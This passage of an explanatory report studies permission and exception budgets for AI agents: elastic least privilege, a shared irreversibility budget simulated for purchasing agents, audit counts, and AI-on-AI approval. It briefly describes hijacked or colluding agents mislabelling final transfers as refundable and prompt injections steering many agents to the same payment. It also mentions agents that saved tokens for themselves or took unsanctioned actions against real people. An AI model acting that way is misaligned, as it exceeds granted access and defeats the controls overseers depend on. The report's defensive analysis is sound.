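If an agent leases the same access in nearly every task, the baseline probably doesn't fit its work. The elastic design handles this with a periodic audit, called plasticity. When an agent has leased the same access in a set share of its recent tasks, say eight of the last ten, the audit proposes adding it to the baseline. It also proposes removing baseline access the agent no longer uses. The owner decides whether to accept each change, and the new baseline must comply with the ceiling and with a separate policy on what an agent may hold permanently.

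Requiring the owner's decision is important because frequent use shows only that the agent needs the access, not that holding it all the time is safe. The researchers also warn that additions that each look reasonable can add up to excessive access.

The exposure limit wouldn't reveal this build-up, because it covers only access above the baseline. If the owner moved write access to A into the baseline, an agent that used to hold it for six minutes per task would hold it all day, but its recorded exposure would go down.

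## A shared budget on irreversible effects across many agents

Under a budget on the access an agent holds over time, a $500 order and a $50,000 order count the same if each takes a second to place. Such a budget also covers only one agent and its helpers, whereas a firm may run dozens of agents that spend its money. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a shared budget for all of a firm's agents, measured by what the firm could lose from their actions. The budget applies to effects that nobody can fully undo, such as payments, deletions and disclosures. The evidence for this design comes mainly from a simulation.

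### Fifty orders that each pass the checks

Suppose a firm has fifty purchasing agents, one for each product line. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, at a limited rate. The firm can tolerate $250,000 of exposure per trading day. On most days the agents buy at different times and the total stays well below that. Then the agents get an alert that a supplier's prices are jumping, and each sensibly decides to buy now. If all fifty place a $50,000 order, the firm has committed $2.5 million, although no agent broke a rule.

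Lowering each agent's cap is a poor remedy. To guarantee the firm's limit, the cap would have to be $5,000 of exposure a day, and one agent might then be unable to place a necessary order while the other 49 had exposure left.

Stockbrokers have the same problem. The SEC, the US securities regulator, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check each order's price and size and to block orders that would exceed a total credit or capital threshold. Knight Capital was the first firm it charged under this rule. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update made Knight's system send more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC (2013) found that Knight's financial controls couldn't stop orders that took the firm past its own total threshold, and that the account that received the trades wasn't linked to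 the controls on overall exposure.

### How much of the budget an effect uses

A cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract can have the same face value, but a firm that regretted them would lose very different amounts. The proposal therefore charges each effect for the loss that would remain after the firm had tried to recover its money, for example through a refund. Since nobody knows that loss in advance, the charge is a cautious estimate:

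*c*<sub>*γ*</sub>(*e*) = the loss that effect *e* stays within with probability *γ*.

Banks call this measure value-at-risk. In the purchasing example, the firm recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but in 95% of cases it loses no more than 52%. At 95% confidence, a $50,000 order therefore costs

0.52 × $50,000 = $26,000,

although the average loss on such an order is only $12,500.

If the budget equals the firm's $250,000 tolerance, the agents can place nine of these orders, which use $234,000. A tenth would bring the total to $260,000, so the system refuses it. The remaining $16,000 is enough for an order of about $30,700. A $250,000 cap on face value would have stopped the agents after five $50,000 orders.

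Some losses have no obvious price. A firm could keep separate budgets for money, lost data and downtime, and block any effect that would exceed one of them. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler allow for separate budgets but test only a money budget.

### Reserve, confirm and cancel

After eight orders, $42,000 of the budget remains. If two agents check the balance at the same moment, each sees enough for a $26,000 charge, and together they spend $52,000. The system prevents this by reserving the money for each charge before the order goes out.

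1. **Reserve.** The system calculates the charge and checks the budgets of the agent, its workflow (the group of agents working on the same process) and the firm. If all three have room, it reserves the charge in all of them in one indivisible step. Otherwise it refuses the order and reserves nothing.
2. **Confirm.** When the purchase goes through, the reserved amount becomes committed. A duplicate confirmation changes nothing.
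3. **Cancel.** If the agent abandons the order, or the firm successfully reverses it, the charge goes back into the budgets.

Committed charges use up the budget until it refills, so a short budget period limits sudden bursts and a long one limits slow accumulation.

A trusted registry, never the agent, sets the charge for each effect. It determines the type of effect from the tool, the address the tool contacts and the form of the request, and later checks the receipt. A hijacked agent therefore can't get a lower charge by calling a final payment refundable. If the registry can't identify an effect, it applies the highest charge among the types that might match.

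Reserving and confirming a charge against the shared budget took 2.6 microseconds in a test on one machine, but that test kept everything in memory and left out crash recovery. A firm with agents in several data centres would need those sites to agree before spending from the same budget. If the connection between them failed, the firm would have to refuse some orders or risk spending the same money twice.

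### What the simulation found

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated the purchasing firm 300 times with different random seeds, for 1,000 time steps each. During the calm period, each agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of proposing a purchase at each step, which produces about 24 proposals in total. A price alert raises the chance to 1 in 20 for 50 steps and adds about 125 proposals. The median purchase is about $15,000.

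With only per-agent limits, the firm exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs. The average loss was 2.4 times the tolerance, or about $600,000. With the shared budget, no run exceeded the tolerance. The average loss was about $120,000, less than half the tolerance, because orders are charged to the budget at 52% but lose 25% on average.

The researchers then changed the number of agents but kept the tolerance at $250,000.

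| Agents | Loss with limits on each agent only | Loss with the shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | About 0.48 times the tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times the tolerance | About 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | About 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times | About 0.48 times |

The figure of 48 is less surprising than it looks, since twenty times as many agents lose twenty times as much. It also assumes that the firm adds 950 agents without raising its tolerance. Routine purchases by fifty agents use about 85% of the budget, so routine purchases by a thousand agents would need about 17 times the budget. The budget would therefore keep the firm within its tolerance mostly by refusing routine purchases.

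In another test, an attacker controlled some of the agents and split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces below the order cap. The individual limits let all of it through. The shared budget let through $459,000 however small the pieces were, because splitting a payment doesn't reduce the total counted against the budget. The simulated firm apparently recovers stolen money at the usual rate. If the attacker kept everything, the firm would lose the full $459,000, well over its tolerance. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced the amount that got through to $200,000.

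A circuit breaker that stopped all the agents once losses reached the tolerance did worse than the budget. Losses reached 1.03 times the tolerance with instant measurement and 2.2 times when the measurement was 50 steps late. The agents may place many more orders before a loss shows up in the accounts.

### The work it blocks

With a budget equal to the tolerance, every routine purchase before the price alert went through, but only 14% of purchases during the alert did. The budget was then empty, so routine purchases had to wait for the refill. Some of the refused orders may have been good, since the agents had a sound reason to buy before prices rose. The simulation counts losses and blocked orders but not the profit the firm missed.

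Halving the budget still let through 93% of routine purchases. Doubling the budget let more of the burst through, but the firm then exceeded its $250,000 loss tolerance in 33% of runs. Spending the full $500,000 in charges corresponds to an average loss of about $240,000, so a loss only slightly above average exceeds the tolerance. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that the risk began to rise once the budget exceeded about 1.5 times the tolerance. A firm that set its budget at that level would give up the margin that protects it when the charges are too low.

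Dividing the budget can protect agents that weren't involved in the burst. When one workflow went rogue under a single shared budget, another completed only 48% of its work. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the total raised this to 89%. The limits add up to more than the whole budget, so a busy workflow can still use some of what a quiet one leaves unused.

Refilling the budget is harder to get right. When the budget reset every period, 72% of a campaign spread over three periods got through. A single budget for all three periods, set at 1.5 times the tolerance, either stopped the agents altogether or made no difference.

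### Exceptions that don't raise the cap

Suppose the tenth $50,000 order is for a part the factory needs to stay open. The agent can ask a person or another authorised approver for an exception. If the approver agrees, the system creates a separate allocation of $26,000, records who approved it, and charges the order to that allocation. The ordinary budget stays at $250,000, with $234,000 used, rather than rising to $260,000.

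Raising the cap would also let the order through, but somebody would have to lower it again afterwards. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guide from the body that oversees US brokers, lists failing to make sure that a temporary increase reverts among firms' faults, along with changing a credit threshold during the day without approval or a documented reason. A separate allocation leaves the cap unchanged, so nobody has to lower it and no other agent can use the extra room.

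It also records two kinds of excess separately. If losses pass $250,000 because someone approved an extra order, the firm chose to take that risk, but if they pass it without any approval, the control failed. The simulation counts only the second case as an overdraw. This distinction is useful to an auditor, but the firm loses the same money either way. A firm could therefore report "no overdraws" with losses well above the tolerance, if someone had approved enough extra orders.

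The approver therefore needs a limit too. In one test, the approver could allow 50 extra effects per period, which let 93% of purchases after the burst go through and added about $75,000 of recorded exposure. But this limit counts effects regardless of their size. Fifty exceptions for orders at the $50,000 cap would add $1.3 million in charges, more than five times the ordinary budget, so limiting the approver in dollars as well would probably be safer.

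### When the charges are wrong

The system can guarantee only that the charges stay within the budget. Whether the losses also stay within it depends on how accurate the charges are. When the researchers halved every charge, the firm exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs, almost the same as when they doubled the budget. When they multiplied the charges by four, the agents completed only 5% of their proposed purchases by value.

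Saltzer and Schroeder argued for default-deny on the grounds that people complain about mistakes that refuse too much but not about mistakes that allow too much. This is also a good reason to start with high charges against the budget, because if the charges are too low, the remaining balance looks adequate until losses occur.

False labels did more damage than uniformly low charges. In one test, colluding agents got the system to treat final transfers as refundable. They moved $1.0 million, and the firm exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs. The registry is supposed to prevent this, but whoever writes its entries can make mistakes, and a mistaken entry has the same effect as a deliberately false one.

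*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows how difficult such entries are to use. A person declares in advance how each tool's action could be reversed, and the system turns this into a score from 0 to 1. An exact reversal can score 1, a reversal with a cost scores less, and an action with no reversal scores 0. With full confidence in the declaration, a booking that loses 10% of its value on cancellation scores 0.9, and one that loses 30% scores 0.7. The system blocks any action that scores below 0.8.

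In tests on simulated customer-service tasks, this improved the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and subject. For one of the stronger models, the score on retail tasks fell from 0.383 to 0.173. Task scores don't measure how much harm the system prevented, so the blocking may have been more useful than these results show. But a retail agent often has to take irreversible actions, and a reversibility score doesn't show whether the customer asked for them. Kang and colleagues also point out that handwritten declarations are easy to inspect but may still be wrong.

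Even when the estimates are accurate, value-at-risk doesn't measure how bad the worst cases are. Suppose a contract has a 4% chance of losing $100,000 and a 96% chance of losing nothing. Its charge at 95% confidence is zero, so agents could sign a hundred such contracts without using any of the budget, although the firm should expect to lose $400,000.

Expected shortfall avoids this by averaging the losses in the worst 5% of cases, which gives $80,000 for this contract. According to the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, expected shortfall captures extreme losses that value-at-risk misses. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler say that their design would work with other measures and that they chose value-at-risk because operators know it and simulating it takes little computation. Value-at-risk may be adequate for payments with limited losses, but it seems a poor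 choice for rare disasters, such as an agent deleting a customer database.

### Losses that rise together

The most serious failure came from the price alert. A shortage that makes every agent buy may also make the purchases harder to reverse, for instance if the supplier stops accepting cancellations. In one test, the alert cut average recovery from 75% to 25%, and the firm then exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs while the balance showed no problem.

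The nine orders in the example show why. They used $234,000 of the budget, but if the firm loses 75% of their value, it loses

9 × $50,000 × 0.75 = $337,500.

This happened because the alert changed the odds of the losses, so a charge based on ordinary days was too low for all nine orders at once. Adding up the charges as if the losses were independent isn't quite the cause. Even if the nine losses rose and fell in perfect step, their total would still stay within $234,000 in 95% of cases, as long as each loss kept its original odds.

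Raising the charges during the alert would help only if the system noticed the alert almost immediately. When detection took five of the alert's 50 steps, the firm still exceeded its tolerance in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten steps was no better than having no detector. This is probably because the agents proposed about 2.5 purchases a step and the budget had room for only about 17, so it was full after roughly seven steps. A detector that took ten steps raised the charges after the system had already started refusing orders.

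Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest labelling workflows that are likely to react to the same events, and raising the charge when many similar proposals arrive together. They call this kind of pricing the central open problem. Until it is solved, a firm could always charge for the bad case. At 75%, a $50,000 order would use $37,500 of the budget, and six orders would fit instead of nine. That rate covers only the average loss during the alert, so a cautious firm would have to charge more.

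### Do agents really act alike?

A shared budget matters most if many agents tend to do the same thing at once. To test this, the researchers analysed 38,452 recorded runs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a public customer-service benchmark. About 22% of the tool calls changed something outside the agent, such as sending a message or issuing a refund.

The τ-bench analysis used 165 tasks with at least three attempts each and treated the attempts as separate agents facing the same situation. It compared how often the agents' actions matched with how often they would match if the actions were shuffled between tasks. Agreement was up to 198 standard deviations above the shuffled level. This mostly shows that agents given the same task take the actions it requires. For example, if a customer asks to cancel a booking, competent agents should all cancel it.

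The AgentDojo result is more informative because the agents had different tasks. They all read a shared resource that contained the same prompt injection. Across 35 such injections, each with at least 20 runs, an average of 84% of the exposed agents carried out the same external action, and the lowest figure was 48%. One poisoned document could therefore lead many agents with unrelated jobs to make the same payment. However, these figures come from benchmark attacks and don't measure how often agents in real companies share a source that an attacker can edit.

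How alike agents seem also depends on the baseline used for comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) re-examined test answers from language models that earlier work had found to agree more than chance would explain. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed, once the analysis allowed for some questions being harder than others. By the same reasoning, a baseline that allowed for each τ-bench task having an obvious right action would leave much less agreement to explain. This hardly matters when a firm sets a budget, because fifty orders cost the same whether the agents share a quirk or have all read the same alert, but it matters more when the firm decides what to do about the agreement.

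One possible remedy is to use models from different companies. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found evidence that this may not help much. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured what remained of each model's behaviour after accounting for the gap between an asset's price and its true value. If this remainder has variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *ρ* between models, the variance of the average over *N* agents is

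(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

Adding agents shrinks the first term but does not shrink the second. The measured variance was 0.021 for one model and could not fall below about 0.010, however many models were added. With fifty independent models, it would have been about 0.0004. Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, while sharing a provider made no significant difference.

Agents that act alike don't always cause harm. In a simulated market, more language-model traders brought the price closer to its true value. But when the researchers gave every trader the same false commentary, claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level without model traders. These simulations used only a few random seeds, and trading may not resemble purchasing or repair work. Still, they suggest that the information that agents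 have in common can matter more than who built them.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* proposes a similar remedy, splitting the agents into groups that face separate environments. The 2026 paper shows that agents can move together even without a shared signal if they rely more on one another when their own evidence is weak. It reports that early experiments on whether AI agents follow the crowd have had mixed results.

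A firm's budget covers only its own agents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents from different firms, built on similar models, may settle on the same strategy without the firms agreeing to it. If fifty companies' agents all order from the same supplier at once, they can together cause a shortage that makes all their orders harder to cancel, even if each company stays within its budget.

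### A commander's budget for drones

An earlier proposal uses the same name for a simpler design. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, published in March, proposes an irreversibility budget for military agents. Each tool call gets a score from 0 to 1. Reading a database scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The system adds up the scores:

*I*(*t*) = *ι*(*a*<sub>1</sub>) + *ι*(*a*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *ι*(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>),

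where *ι*(*a*) is the score of action *a*. A commander sets the budget for each mission. When the total reaches it, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue, and the commander decides whether to refill the budget. The agent also has to show its planned actions and how much of the budget they would use, so that a person can step in before it runs out.

A group of agents also has a collective budget, in addition to each agent's own. In a hypothetical scenario, eight surveillance drones have 5.0 units each and 25.0 together. Their individual budgets add up to 40, so if all eight use units at the same rate, the collective budget runs out when each has used about 3.1. This addresses the same problem as in the example of the fifty purchasing agents. Sahoo hasn't tested the design and acknowledges that its measures still need calibration.

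When scores are added, a commander can follow the total under pressure, and a reviewer can check it afterwards from a list of actions. But each score has a maximum of 1, so the worst possible action uses no more of the budget than ten actions that score 0.1. A budget of 5.0 alone would allow five weapon-release authorisations before the pause. An action like that needs a ceiling or its own approval every time.

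The pause also comes only after the total reaches the limit, so a drone that has used 4.9 units can still take an action that scores 1 and end at 5.9. If eight drones each take such an action at once when the group has used 24.9 units, the group could reach 32.9. Reserving the units before each action would prevent this.

A sum can also understate the harm when one thing backs up another, as with the reactor pumps. If a database has two copies, deleting either one might score 0.1, but deleting both would destroy the data and still count as only 0.2. A sum can overstate the harm too. If two drones report the same position to the same recipient, the second message may reveal nothing new, yet it uses as much of the budget as the first.

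Mohammadi and Bindschaedler argue that simple addition suits a few closely supervised agents better than a large group whose losses may rise together. Their own system also adds charges, but it bases each charge on a possible loss and lets the next charge rise when agents respond to a common event. In the database example, the second deletion would need a much larger charge than the first, and the system could set that charge only if someone had specified that the two copies held the same data.

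## How exception budgets are set and audited

Each exception budget needs someone to set the limit and someone to check that the total stayed below it. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Unit counted | Who sets the cap | At the cap | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor containment (practice) | Leakage per day | The NRC, through its rules and the plant's licence | The operator repairs valves or seals | The operator tests, and the NRC oversees |
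| Reactor equipment outages (practice) | Days, or added risk of an accident | The NRC | The operator repairs the item, takes another permitted action or shuts down | NRC inspectors |
| Aircraft faults (practice) | Days, flights or flying hours for each fault | The regulator, though an airline can be stricter | The aircraft stays on the ground unless the airline gets an extension | The regulator |
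| Hospital emergency access (practice) | Openings, for review only | Nobody | There is no cap | The hospital |
| Budget-aware role-based access control (proposal) | Points for each permission used | The employer | The system flags the person | The employer |
| Claude Code's auto mode (practice) | Refused actions, not exceptions | Anthropic | The agent stops and asks, if a user is present | Anthropic and testers it hires |
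| Codex inside OpenAI (practice) | No total | Nobody | There is no cap | OpenAI's security team |
| Elastic least privilege (proposal) | Weighted minutes of elevated privilege | The organisation | The issuer revokes all elevated access | The agent's owner |
| Irreversibility budget (simulation) | Possible loss in dollars | The firm | The system refuses the action unless an approver makes a separate allocation | The firm |

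For reactors and aircraft, an outside regulator sets or approves the limits and checks compliance. With AI agents, the company that runs or sells the agent usually does both. That company can raise its exception budget the same day it becomes inconvenient, so an auditor also needs a record of who changed the budget and why.

### Setting a cap from tolerated loss

One method is to decide how much loss is tolerable in a year, estimate what one unit of exception costs on average, and divide. As an illustration with assumed figures, suppose that an agent with elevated privilege has a 1 in 10,000 chance each hour of causing a $200,000 loss. An elevated hour then costs

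1/10,000 × $200,000 = $20,

and a firm that tolerates an expected loss of $1,000 a year can afford

$1,000 ÷ $20 = 50 elevated hours.

The $1,000 loss is an average. Over the 50 hours, the firm has about a 1 in 200 chance of losing $200,000, and otherwise it loses nothing. If a loss of that size would bankrupt the firm, an average is the wrong basis for the cap, and the access probably belongs under a ceiling.

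The least certain input is the 1 in 10,000. A firm might hope to confirm it from experience, but that takes a very long time for a rare event. To be 95% confident that the chance is no higher than 1 in 10,000, the firm needs a run of *n* hours without an incident that would have had at most a 5% probability at that rate:

(1 − 1/10,000)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 30,000 hours.

At 50 hours a year, accumulating the required 30,000 hours without an incident would take 600 years. Six hundred agents could supply the hours in one year, but only if their work is comparable. A new model or a new kind of attack also makes the old hours less informative, and a single incident raises the requirement to about 47,000 hours. After its first 50 hours without an incident, the firm could conclude only that the chance of an incident was below about 6% an hour, which is nearly 600 times the assumed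 figure.

Simulations have the same limitation. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler saw no overdraws in 300 runs of their shared budget, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1.3% on the chance of an overdraw per run. If each run represents a trading day, a 1.3% chance would mean about three overdraws in a 250-day year. The bound applies only to the simulated firm and assumes correct charges.

If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, each hour carries an expected loss of $200 and the 50 hours together carry $10,000, ten times what the firm meant to tolerate. The cap should have been five hours. As with the mispriced charges in the shared budget, the log would look the same in either case until something went wrong.

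The calculation is still useful because it shows that the firm could also reduce the worst loss. If it limits the agent's payments so that the worst loss is $20,000, the same tolerance allows 500 hours. An engineer can test a payment limit in an afternoon, but testing whether a chance is really 1 in 10,000 takes longer.

### Setting a cap from recorded demand

Another method is to record how much elevated privilege an agent uses and set the cap a little above that. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise companies to collect at least 30 days of data on their highest-risk agents before tuning the rules that detect unusual behaviour. Companies could use the same records to set a cap, though the guidance isn't about exception budgets.

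Thirty days is a short record, though. Suppose the agent used 95 minutes of elevated privilege on its busiest day and the owner makes that the daily cap. If days vary at random, a new day has a 1 in 31 chance of exceeding all of the previous 30, so the cap would interrupt the agent about 12 times a year. The record may also miss quarter-end work.

A more serious problem is that a log shows what the agent used, which may be more than it needed. An agent that holds write access for an hour to do six minutes of work would get the full hour in its next budget. An attack during the recording period would raise the cap too.

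*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes a partial remedy: replaying recorded tasks, both ordinary and attacked, under many different settings. The best settings would let ordinary work through with few requests to the owner but exhaust the budget early in an attack. The owner would then choose among several candidates, each with a different balance of interruptions and exposure. The proposal is part of a research agenda and has no results so far. Replay also can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal that wasn't in the recording.

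If the log shows a real need for 80 hours of access but the firm's risk tolerance allows only 50, granting all 80 raises the expected loss from $1,000 to $1,600 a year. That may be sensible, but the firm should make the decision openly. It could also narrow the access to reduce the expected loss per hour, or give some of the work to a person.

### Setting a cap by category

A firm can sort exceptions into classes with fixed allowances, as airlines do with faults, so that it doesn't have to estimate the risk of each one. Some platforms already have suitable classes. GitHub's repository roles, from least to most access, are Read, Triage, Write, Maintain and Admin, and AWS labels every action as List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. A firm might allow unlimited reads, but only ten hours of writes and one hour of permission changes a month.

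Fixed time allowances for each class of operation are easy to check, like an airline's repair intervals. But an hour of writing to a test database uses as much of the allowance as an hour of writing to payroll, so the classes should depend on the resource as well as the operation. Someone also has to choose the size of each allowance, such as ten hours, and that choice is a guess without a risk tolerance or a record of demand. Operators can also start with a fixed allowance and extend it based on a risk calculation, as nuclear plants do with risk-informed completion times.

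### Error budgets for online services

Site reliability engineers have a budget that they can check against frequent measurements. They set a target for how often a service must work, and the error budget is the amount of failure that the target leaves over. A 99.9% target over 30 days allows

0.1% × 30 × 24 × 60 = 43.2 minutes of failure.

In Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a Google speaker says that product managers and reliability engineers set the target, and monitoring then shows how much of the budget remains. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* explains that availability is part of the company's customer contracts, so missing a target may lose the company money and damage its reputation.

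*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes what a Google team might do when it has spent its error budget. In the example, a game service receives a million requests in four weeks, so a 99.9% target allows 1,000 errors. If the service has had more than 1,000 errors in the previous four weeks, the team halts all releases and other changes except security fixes and work on the most urgent problems. Changes can resume once the service is back within its target, which happens as old errors drop out of the four-week window.

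Even when some of the budget remains, the policy requires the team to write a review with at least one top-priority fix if a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget (200 errors in this example). The chief technology officer settles disputes about the calculation. Thurgood says the policy is meant to let a team concentrate on reliability when the data show a need for it, not to punish the team.

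Halting releases makes sense because changes cause roughly 70% of outages in Thurgood's example. Google Cloud (2018) describes a freeze on new features as the standard response when bad releases exceed the budget, but says teams can treat it as a last resort.

Parts of this would carry over to agents. A team that had used up its exceptions could suspend new ones, apart from urgent repairs, and find out why the baseline didn't fit its work. The 20% rule would also be easy to copy, so that a single task using a fifth of the month's elevated hours would trigger a review while there was still budget left.

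Measurement works less well for exception budgets than for error budgets. A service with a million requests produces enough errors for the team to see its failure rate. An hour of elevated access that ends without visible harm is very little evidence about the risk, as the 30,000-hour calculation shows, and some harm, such as a copied database, may stay hidden for months. Because an exception budget limits opportunities for failure rather than failures that have happened, teams can correct it from experience much more slowly than an error budget.

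### What NIST asks of exceptions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of controls that auditors often work from. NIST published the current revision in September 2020 and made a minor update in August 2025.

Control SC-7(5) contains the default-deny rule: "Deny network communications traffic by default and allow network communications traffic by exception". The rule covers traffic in both directions, so it applies to an agent's outbound traffic. Open Security Architecture, a website that reproduces the catalogue, marks this control for systems where a breach would have a moderate or high impact.

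Control SC-7(4), on external telecommunications services, requires the organisation to document each exception to its traffic policy with "a supporting mission or business need and duration of that need". The organisation must also review the exceptions at a frequency it chooses and remove any that no longer have an explicit need.

These rules require a reason, a stated duration and a review, but they don't require a lease that expires automatically. An exception that nobody needs any more could therefore stay open until the next review, as it could under the quarterly reviews that AWS recommends. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) is stricter and would limit agents' access to sensitive systems to the duration of the immediate task.

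Under SC-7(3), organisations limit the number of their external network connections, because fewer connections are easier to monitor. AC-3(10) provides for an audited override of access controls, for example when someone's life is in danger. The organisation defines the conditions for an override and the roles that can use it.

SC-7(3) is the closest of these to a budget, but it applies to the number of connections, and the organisation sets that number. Under SC-7(4), an organisation can have any number of exceptions, as long as it documents the need for each one and reviews it. The SC-7 controls cover only network traffic, so an auditor has to look elsewhere in the catalogue for limits on tools and accounts.

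### What an auditor should count

An auditor first has to decide what counts as one exception. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a grant, which gives an agent part of a user's authority under stated conditions, from an approval, in which a person confirms a sensitive operation or expands the grant. The two totals can differ a lot. One approval may cover 300 later actions if the user clicks "always allow", and a policy that grants access automatically produces no approvals. The log should therefore record grants, approvals and uses of each grant separately.

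Six counts cover most of what can go wrong.

| Exceptions | Where the auditor looks | What a high count may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Open now | The grant log | Exceptions are accumulating and may combine into new routes |
| Expired but not revoked | The resource, by trying the old credential | Leases end on paper only |
| Never used | The grant log against the record of calls | Agents or staff request access just in case |
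| Renewed | The grant log | The agent has standing access in practice, or the baseline is too narrow |
| Refused | The log of requests | The cap is too tight, or an attacker is trying to get more access |
| Granted outside the log | The resource's own list of permissions and calls | The budget doesn't cover all the access the agent has |

A low count of refusals can be a warning too. If reviewers have refused no requests all year, the requests may all have been sound, or the reviewers may have stopped reading them.

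The last row is the most important and the hardest to count, because by definition the log has no evidence of it. The auditor has to start at the resource, list everyone and everything that can use it, and look for access that no grant explains. This would have found the tokens that Microsoft's repair agent saved for itself, if they were still valid. The auditor can check the total the same way. If the budget shows 50 elevated hours but the database recorded 58 hours of privileged sessions, the agent had eight hours that nobody counted.

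The auditor also needs records that neither the agent nor its operator can alter. The AWS and SANS guidance recommends keeping every prompt, tool call and response in storage where nobody can change them. This protects the records once they are written, but current agent software often can't prove that a recorded approval was genuine.

Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) examined ten agent runtimes in *Approve What, Exactly?* and concluded from the runtimes' programming interfaces that none produces an approval record an outsider can verify. In four of the eight runtimes where they could measure it, the action could change between approval and execution, so a log might show that a manager approved a $500 refund when the agent paid $5,000. None of the seven runtimes they could test for flooding limited how many approval requests an agent could send in one run. They propose tying each approval to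 the exact effect. This prevented changes after approval in their own scripted tests, but those tests don't show whether people read what they approve.

*Context Kubernetes* (2026) found a related weakness in four enterprise agent platforms. None delivered approvals through a channel that the agent could neither read nor write, and none required separate proof of identity for the approval. Both surveys are small, and vendors may have changed their products since. Still, an auditor of such a system should check the approval log against the resource's records.

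Because permission policies change, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping old versions so that an auditor can judge a past action by the rules that applied then. It also recommends giving each agent a short-lived identity for one task, which ties a log entry to a particular job instead of to a user who may have had twenty agents running.

### When the requester and the reviewer are both AI

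*AI Security Priorities* is an agenda for the whole field, based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. They ranked permission frameworks for agents as its third most important priority, partly because two-party approval, a common safeguard, gets weaker when AI agents take both roles.

Two-party approval requires one person to propose a sensitive action and another to agree to it. NIST explains in its principle of predicate permission that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to cause serious damage. This protection depends on the two parties making different mistakes. Gekker and colleagues argue that two agents trained on similar data probably share blind spots, and that the same hostile input may fool both.

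Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that 10% of hostile documents fool the requesting agent and 10% fool the reviewing agent. If the two fail independently, both fail on 1% of the documents. If the same documents fool both, the figure is 10% and the reviewer adds nothing. In general, with a failure rate *p* and a correlation *ρ* between the failures, both fail with probability

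*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

which is 5.5% for a correlation of 0.5. The second agent then removes less than half of the danger, although the log shows two approvals every time.

Gekker and colleagues advise against relying on agents to review one another as a main safeguard. They prefer human review, limits built into hardware, or formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system has a certain property. They also want each request to be easy to understand, because human reviewers are prone to approval fatigue.

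The argument rests on expert reasoning rather than measurement, and some of the experts have a commercial interest in it. One co-founded a company that sells monitoring tools for agents, which the paper discloses, and RAND, a research institute, had independent reviewers check for bias. The advice seems right about what an AI review should count as, but AI reviewers can still be useful. Claude Code's classifier did better than the human testers, and because it doesn't see tool outputs, its mistakes should overlap less with the agent's. An auditor could accept such a reviewer as a filter but shouldn't record its agreement as a second, independent approval.

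### A fixed cap, review alone or no exceptions

An owner who doubts the numbers behind a cap has two simpler options: allow no exceptions, or allow any number and review them.

Allowing no exceptions is the easiest policy to audit, because any access above the baseline is a violation. It suits an agent with one narrow job, such as summarising the issues in a single repository. For more varied work, it tends to push owners to add the extra access to the baseline. If an agent needs write access for ten minutes a day and can't get an exception, its owner may leave that access on all day, 144 times as long as the work requires.

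If exceptions are unlimited but reviewed, no sound request is blocked for lack of budget. This works well when people can undo mistakes and reviewers keep up, but the hospital logs show how easily exceptions become routine. Wrong approvals also increase with the number of requests. If a reviewer wrongly approves 2% of a hijacked agent's requests, 500 requests lead to about 10 wrong approvals and 5,000 lead to about 100.

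A cap of five grants would stop that agent at five, however poor the reviewer was. It would also block legitimate work that needed further grants until someone stepped in, and five grants may be enough to do serious damage. The cap's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement at the time of the request, but someone has to choose the number beforehand, often with little evidence, which is its main weakness.

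The rule for exceptions should probably differ by type of access, even for a single agent. Review alone may be enough for changes that are easy to reverse. A cap on exceptions is more useful where harm is hard to undo but the owner can tolerate a little of it, as long as urgent work can draw on a separate allocation with its own limit. Allowing no exceptions is safer where a single misuse would be intolerable.

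The case for capping agents' exceptions still depends largely on simulations and on experience in other fields. An owner who is unsure what cap to set could run one for a month without enforcing it and log the requests it would have refused. The owner could then review the log to see how much useful work the cap would block, but would learn almost nothing about the harm it would prevent if the month passed without incident.

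## Where software permissions differ from physical barriers

Much of the practical experience with capped exceptions comes from reactors and aircraft. That experience applies to agents only as far as a software permission behaves like a pipe through a wall or a pump that is out of service. Some of the best evidence on how closely it does comes from security tests in 2026, in which agents reached the systems of real people and companies.

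### The 2026 test incidents

AI companies and government institutes test agents' hacking skills on simulated networks. The testers usually switch off the filters that block hacking in released products, so the limits on the network matter more.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of such an exercise at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

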